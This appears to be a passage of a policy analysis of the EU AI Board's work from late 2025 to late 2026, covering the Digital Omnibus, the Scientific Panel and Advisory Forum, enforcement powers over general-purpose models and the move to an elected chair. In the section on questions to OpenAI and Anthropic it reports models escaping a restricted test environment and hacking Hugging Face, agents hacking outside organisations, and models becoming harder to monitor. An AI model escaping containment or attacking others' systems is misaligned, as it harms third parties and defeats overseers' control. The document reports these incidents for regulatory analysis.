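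The AI Act, however, depends less on any single regulator. No national authority leads a case for the whole EU, so the Bundesnetzagentur can ban the recruitment program in Germany without waiting for Lithuania to act. Under data protection law, a slow lead authority can delay a case for everyone, which is partly why the power to issue binding decisions exists. The Board's lack of that power therefore matters less, except when an authority ignores misuse in its own country.

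### The meetings from October 2025 to March 2026

The full Board met three times in this period and spent much of its time on subjects other than enforcement. Denmark chaired the fifth meeting, on 24 October 2025. According to ERTICO, a transport technology organisation that summarised the Commission's account, the Commission presented its Apply AI Strategy, a plan to get more industries to use AI, and members discussed how to carry it out. Members also discussed their difficulties in applying the AI Act and what help they needed from the Commission.

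Some governments had expected the Board to decide at this meeting whether to support a pause in the Act. ERTICO's summary mentions no such decision, but it does include the Commission's outline of its preparations for the Digital Omnibus, so by then the question was moving from the Board to the ordinary process for changing EU law. The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November, and the Board held its sixth meeting on 4 December.

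Cyprus, which then held the Council presidency, chaired the seventh meeting on 20 March 2026 and reported on the Omnibus negotiations, a week after governments had agreed their position in the Council. According to the European Commission's *Seventh AI Board meeting* (2026), members also exchanged experience with regulatory sandboxes and heard about the second draft of the code of practice on labelling AI-generated content. That draft included comments governments had sent through the Board.

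Members also endorsed three sub-group reports, almost certainly the three papers on technical standards that the Commission has since published. Standards help coordination because they give inspectors in all 27 member states the same technical criteria. The public guide describes how a joint committee of two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, is writing them, and explains that a standard gives companies a presumption of conformity only after the EU's Official Journal has cited it.

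Of the three reports, the one on the survey of national delegations is probably the most useful to the Commission, which has to consult the Board before it requests new standards. That report covers the following 12 months. The Omnibus has since required the Commission to request standards to help companies that must comply with both the AI Act and a product safety law. None of the reports could make up for the delay in the standards.

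### Moving supervision to the AI Office

The original Act let the AI Office supervise an AI system when the same provider had developed both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. The Omnibus made that power exclusive and extended it to cases where companies in the same group had developed the system and the model, and to AI systems in the largest online platforms and search engines.

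If the company in the recruitment example had built its program on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office would have handled the case from the start, and Lithuania would have had no national ban to dispute. Employers that use the program would still answer to their national authorities, so different supervisors could separately investigate a fault in the program and an employer's misuse of it.

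National authorities still supervise AI used in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, as well as certain systems that police forces, border agencies and financial institutions provide, even when one company made both the model and the system. These exceptions don't apply to systems built into the very large platforms and search engines.

The official argument for the change is consistency. According to the recitals of the Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Commission already supervises the general-purpose models and the largest platforms, whose reach extends across the EU. There is also a practical argument, because keeping the work at national level would have required 117 full-time staff across the member states, according to a Commission estimate in a working paper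 published by the Council of the EU. That is only about four people per country, but several governments had said they could not find people with the necessary skills. According to the same paper, money already spent on national authorities is not wasted, because they keep the rest of the supervision.

The main objection is that the AI Office may not have enough staff either. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in late July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Under the Omnibus, the Office is to receive adequate resources, but the amount depends on the EU's annual budget. National authorities, which are closer to the people who complain, also lose the power to act directly against some of the most widely used AI systems.

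In return, they gain the right to ask the Office to act. An authority with well-founded suspicions sends a reasoned request through its country's single point of contact. Within four months, the Office must say whether it will use its powers, and explain its reasons if it won't. If the Office refuses, the authority cannot appeal to the Board. The Office must also notify a country's authority before banning a system from that country's market, and it can ask national inspectors to investigate on its behalf.

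Central supervision is probably better for a chatbot that one company offers in the same form in every member state, provided that the Office can hire enough specialists. Twenty-seven authorities examining the same system would duplicate work and might reach different conclusions. The argument is weaker for a recruitment tool, because its effects depend more on national employment law and on how employers use it.

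The Board still has a good deal to coordinate, because national authorities remain responsible for the many AI systems whose providers did not develop the underlying model, most of the employers and public bodies that use AI, and nearly all AI in regulated products. These authorities must also inform the Board when they work with the AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose AI system that customers can use directly for a high-risk purpose, such as a chatbot that an employer uses to screen applicants.

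The Board has a more immediate task in coordinating regulatory sandboxes. The Act requires the AI Office and the national authorities to coordinate their sandbox work within the Board. Every member state must have at least one sandbox in operation by 2 August 2027, alone or jointly with others, and the Office may open its own for the systems it supervises.

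## Work with the AI Office, the Scientific Panel and the Advisory Forum, June to November 2026

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, six days after the Digital Omnibus gave it more systems to supervise. National authorities and the Commission began enforcing the Act's new transparency rules on the same day, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). By then the Commission had set up the Act's two other advisory bodies, the Scientific Panel and the Advisory Forum, which started work in June, 21 months after the Board first met.

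### The Scientific Panel and the Advisory Forum

The Panel's members are experts who serve in a personal capacity and must be independent of every AI provider. The Forum's members speak for companies, civil society groups and universities. Their legal tasks differ too:

| | Scientific Panel | Advisory Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Article 68 and a Commission implementing act | Article 67 |
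| Members | Up to 60 independent experts | A balance of commercial and non-commercial interests, with no fixed number, plus five permanent members such as the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity |
| Who appoints them | The Commission, which consults the Board on the number of experts | The Commission |
| Whom it advises | The AI Office, and national authorities that ask for help | The Board and the Commission |
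| What it can start on its own | A qualified alert about a model; a request that the Commission seek information from a company | Its own sub-groups and annual report, but opinions only on request |

The Panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the heavier "systemic risk" duties. An alert may lead to action against a company, and the Forum has no equivalent power. The Forum gives opinions only on request, but the Board can make that request, so governments can get advice from outside the Commission without the Commission's consent. The Board has no similar right to request work from the Panel. National authorities can call on the Panel's experts but may have to pay for the help, as Novelli and colleagues note.

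The Forum held its first meeting on 19 June and its second on 16 November. At the second, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*, members adopted rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs for two years. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, which works on digital rights, represents the non-commercial members. Catarina Santos Nunes of Starkdata, a Portuguese analytics company, represents the commercial ones. The AI Office presented topics it wanted advice on, and members split into groups to discuss AI companions or AI agents.

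Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the Panel, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair. The Panel held a special meeting with the Commission's Henna Virkkunen on 9 October and met in person for the first time on 23 November. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, members are planning their first work on evaluations, cyber risk, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

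The three bodies also began to deal with one another directly. Jean Carberry, who chaired the Board for Ireland, spoke to the Forum on 16 November with Ó hÉigeartaigh and Moës. Two days later Ó hÉigeartaigh and Lázaro Cabrera spoke to the Board. The Commission says both conversations explored "synergies" and reports no joint project or permanent arrangement. The conversations were still useful for governments, which otherwise hear about the Panel's work mainly from the AI Office.

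### The Board's part in supervising general-purpose models

Articles 90 to 93 of the AI Act set out the Commission's main powers over general-purpose models and give the Board a different role at each step:

| Step | What happens | The Board's role |
|---|---|---|
| Expert alert (Article 90) | The Panel sends the AI Office a reasoned warning about a model | Informed before the Commission uses its powers in response |
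| Request for information (Article 91) | The Commission asks a company for documents or answers | Not consulted; informed, at least after an alert |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | The AI Office, or experts acting for the Commission, test the model | Consulted beforehand |
| Corrective measures (Article 93) | The Commission asks the company to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Not consulted; informed, at least after an alert |

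The words "at least after an alert" reflect an ambiguity in Article 90, which requires the AI Office to "inform the Board of any measure according to Articles 91 to 94". Read alone, this requirement covers every request for information and every corrective measure. But it comes at the end of a paragraph about the Panel's alerts, so the Commission could argue that it applies only when an alert started the case. The broader reading is more convincing, because the Board must also advise on the rules for general-purpose models and can hardly do so without knowing how the Office enforces them.

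Governments therefore have their strongest position before an evaluation, when the Office must ask for their views. Even then, the Act sets no minimum consultation period and doesn't require the Office to follow the advice. An evaluation can be intrusive, since the Commission may demand access to a model's source code, but a recall would affect far more people, and the Commission can order one without asking the Board. The Board also has no formal say when the Commission closes a case by accepting a company's promises to reduce a systemic risk and making them binding, or when it imposes a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

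Governments can also act through their market surveillance authorities, which can ask the Commission to use these powers when they need its help with their own work. These requests don't have to go through the Board.

### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The first test of these arrangements came within weeks. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to a New York Times report (summarised in Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, 2026). By mid-October, the EU was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations (Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

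After the special meeting on 9 October, the Panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to the two companies. The Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment, safety and security. According to a Rapporteur article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

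The Commission's announcement doesn't cite an article, but requests of this kind fall under Article 91, so the Office did not have to consult the Board. The announcement also doesn't mention a qualified alert, so the Office had to tell governments about the requests under the broader reading of Article 90 but not under the narrow one.

Governments heard about the incidents at the Board's September and November meetings, and the Commission described its enforcement work in September, before the Panel's special meeting. The Panel had more influence on the questions than the Board did, even though the Board represents the countries where any damage would have occurred. That was reasonable for technical questions about containment, but governments would have had more to contribute on which national systems the agents had reached. The Office could have asked them about this even though it had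 no legal duty to.

If the companies' answers are insufficient, the AI Office could evaluate the models, but it would have to consult the Board. The Commission expects the next Board meeting in early March 2027, so an earlier consultation would have to be in writing or at an extra meeting. In an open letter, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three organisations that work on AI policy, call on the Commission to be ready to use the full range of measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

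The Act may not cover the incidents, because it generally exempts testing before a model's release and the Hugging Face attack began in a test. A company could argue that the exemption applies to everything that follows from such a test. But the exemption exists to let developers experiment before they put a product on the market, and an attack on another company's systems is hard to describe as part of an experiment. The case for enforcement would be stronger if some of the breaches involved models that were already on sale. The Board could issue an opinion on how to read the exemption, but the Commission would decide first, and the EU's courts would make the final decision.

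### The second adequacy assessment

The Board had more influence over the code of practice on AI-generated content, which sets out how companies can mark and label such material. It discussed the second draft in March and reviewed the final version at its eighth meeting, on 11 June 2026. On 9 July the Commission and the Board confirmed that the code was an adequate voluntary tool for meeting the Act's transparency duties, according to the European Commission.

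The process was less rushed than the one for the code on general-purpose models in 2025. Governments had four weeks between the June meeting and the assessment, and companies had more than three weeks before the duties began to apply on 2 August. In 2025, companies had one day, and the Board did not meet to discuss the final text.

The second code also matters more to the national authorities because it covers deployers (the companies and public bodies that use generative AI) as well as providers, and national authorities supervise most deployers. A broadcaster that labels synthetic video as the code recommends can now cite an assessment that its own government helped to make, but a national inspector could still find that it had broken the law.

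The Omnibus took effect eighteen days after the assessment, so the next time the Commission could approve a code that the Board considered inadequate.

### The meetings of 11 June, 17 September and 18 November

The code was one of many items at the June meeting, which Cyprus chaired. The Commission introduced the new Panel and Forum and presented its Tech Sovereignty Package, which includes a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act. Members reviewed progress in setting up national market surveillance authorities. According to Digital Watch, they also endorsed more documents from a sub-group, though none of the endorsed documents on the Commission's page about the Board has that meeting's date.

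Cyprus also announced that Moldova had become an observer. Moldova first attended on 17 September, almost a year after Ukraine's first meeting. The Commission had granted Ukraine observer status after a request in March 2025, according to *Ukraine joins the European AI Board* (2025) by Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation. Both countries are candidates for EU membership and would have to apply the Act if they joined. As observers they cannot vote, but they can follow how other governments organise supervision. Ukraine also used its first meeting to present its plans for adopting the Act.

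The September meeting, the first under Ireland, dealt more with enforcement than earlier meetings. The Watcher Post's *AI Board, focus su AI Act e cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the Commission described the new capabilities of the most advanced models and some recent incidents. The Commission also presented an action plan on cybersecurity and AI, which includes facilities for testing how well such models can carry out or prevent cyberattacks. Members discussed the transparency rules, cooperation between market surveillance authorities and the recommendations on AI literacy that the Omnibus now requires the Board to adopt.

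One proposal would let national market surveillance authorities second staff to the European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises the EU institutions' own use of AI. Secondments could give national officials practical experience before the high-risk rules apply in December 2027, but they would take specialists away from authorities that have too few.

On 18 November the Board returned to a broader agenda. Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI since June, presented a forthcoming blueprint for AI in industry, and the Board heard an overview of the *Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* from one of its authors. The Commission reported on help for small companies and on national rules for testing autonomous vehicles on the road. Members reviewed recent incidents and the automation of AI research, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its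 tenth meeting* (2026). Governments also compared their experience with AI literacy, sandboxes, the appointment of market surveillance authorities and prohibited practices. The last two were already subject to duties in force, and the deadline for appointing authorities had passed more than 15 months earlier.

With so many presentations in one day, members could have had little time for each. But the meeting also settled a question about the Board's organisation that had been open since 2024.

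### From a rotating chair to an elected one

The AI Act leaves the selection of the chair to the Board's rules of procedure. The members' first rules, published by the European Commission (2024), temporarily gave the chair to Hungary, Poland and Denmark in turn, until 31 December 2025. The terms matched the countries' six-month Council presidencies, except that Hungary's began only with the Board's second meeting, on 10 December 2024, and so lasted about three weeks.

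In March 2025, members created a sub-group to review the rules. They hoped to replace the rotating chair with an elected one, but governments could not agree on the changes in time for the meeting of 4 December 2025. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's AI regulatory body set to retain rotating leadership model until mid-2026* that the Board would probably extend the rotation by six months and give the chair to Cyprus. Cyprus chaired the two meetings in the first half of 2026, and Ireland took over in the second half, with talks still unfinished.

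Members endorsed new rules on 18 November 2026, 20 months after setting up the sub-group. They will now elect a chair to a two-year term. The first meeting under the new rules will be in March 2027, when the chair would have passed to Lithuania under the old rotation.

A longer term should help the chair deal with the AI Office as an equal. Cyprus and Ireland each chaired two meetings, hardly enough to learn the work, while the Office's staff stayed throughout. At the 2026 rate, an elected chair would lead about eight meetings. Experience is also useful because, under the 2024 rules, the chair had a say in whether the Board voted in a meeting or in writing.

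The change may put small countries at a disadvantage. The rotation guaranteed each of them a turn as chair, but a government now needs enough support from the others. Larger administrations can also more easily spare an official for two years. The rotation also linked the Board to the Council. When Cyprus reported on the Omnibus negotiations in March 2026, it was both leading them and chairing the Board. An elected chair will usually come from a country that doesn't hold the presidency, which may make the Board less useful for following legislation but leave it more time to apply it.

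### Too many advisers, one secretariat and too few staff

Before the Panel and the Forum were set up, Novelli and colleagues proposed merging them. They argued that the two bodies' roles overlapped, and that the Panel's knowledge would reach the Board only indirectly, through the AI Office, which has no vote on the Board. They said a single body could combine scientific advice with the views of business and civil society, and use sub-committees to protect specialist expertise. If a merger was impossible, they suggested a joint annual report.

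The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic are a good argument for keeping the Panel separate. Its members helped draft questions for two companies under scrutiny, and they could do so credibly because the Act requires them to be independent of AI providers. The Forum exists partly to represent such companies and their competitors. A merged body would have had to exclude its industry members from the work, which would in effect have recreated the Panel. The criticism about indirect advice was fairer. The Panel chair's visit to the Board in November only partly answers it, because no one is required to repeat the visit. A joint annual report would still be an easy improvement.

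Merging the advisory bodies would not help close another gap, between the Commission teams that enforce the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. ChatGPT now falls under the Digital Services Act as a very large search engine, while the AI Act covers the models behind it. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, whose analysis Uuk summarises, recommends that the two teams connect their risk assessments.

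The Board's dependence on the Commission is a more serious weakness. The AI Office is the Board's secretariat and its main source of information about general-purpose models, which the Office supervises. If the Office handled a case badly, governments might learn of it only from the Office or the press. The other two bodies provide little check on the Office, because it suggests subjects to the Forum and sets out its own priorities for the Panel. Novelli and colleagues are also concerned that the Commission could keep the Office's work secret by using an exception in the EU's law on public access to documents, which lets institutions withhold papers to protect companies' commercial interests.

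They suggest turning the Office into a separate agency, like the European Medicines Agency, with its own legal personality and more distance from the Commission's politics. But they acknowledge that an agency could become isolated from other EU institutions, that its decisions might lack democratic legitimacy, and that research shows existing agencies tend to stay close to the Commission department responsible for their field. The gain in independence could therefore be small. A few staff who worked for the Board's chair instead of the Commission would probably do more for governments at far lower cost. However, the Act assigns the secretariat to the Office, so Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to create a separate secretariat.

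By October 2026 the most common complaint was that enforcement was too slow. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, said the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-moving technology and that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. The New York Times reported that shortages of staff and money had hampered the work, and that the AI Office's safety unit had only about 40 people. The three policy organisations wrote in their open letter that the strictest duties rest largely on what companies declare about themselves. They urged the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, for example on computing power and test results.

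The timing partly excuses the Commission. It had no power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models until 2 August, and less than four months later it had formally questioned two of the largest developers. It now also has the Panel, whose experts can carry out evaluations on its behalf. But asking questions is the easiest step, and to test a company's answers the Office needs engineers who can examine the models, a job part-time advisers cannot do for them.

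The Board can recommend that the Commission hire more people, but it has no budget to fund them. The governments its members represent can influence the EU's annual budget through the Council, which agrees it with Parliament. A government that complains at the Board about weak enforcement can ask its finance ministry to support more posts for the AI Office.
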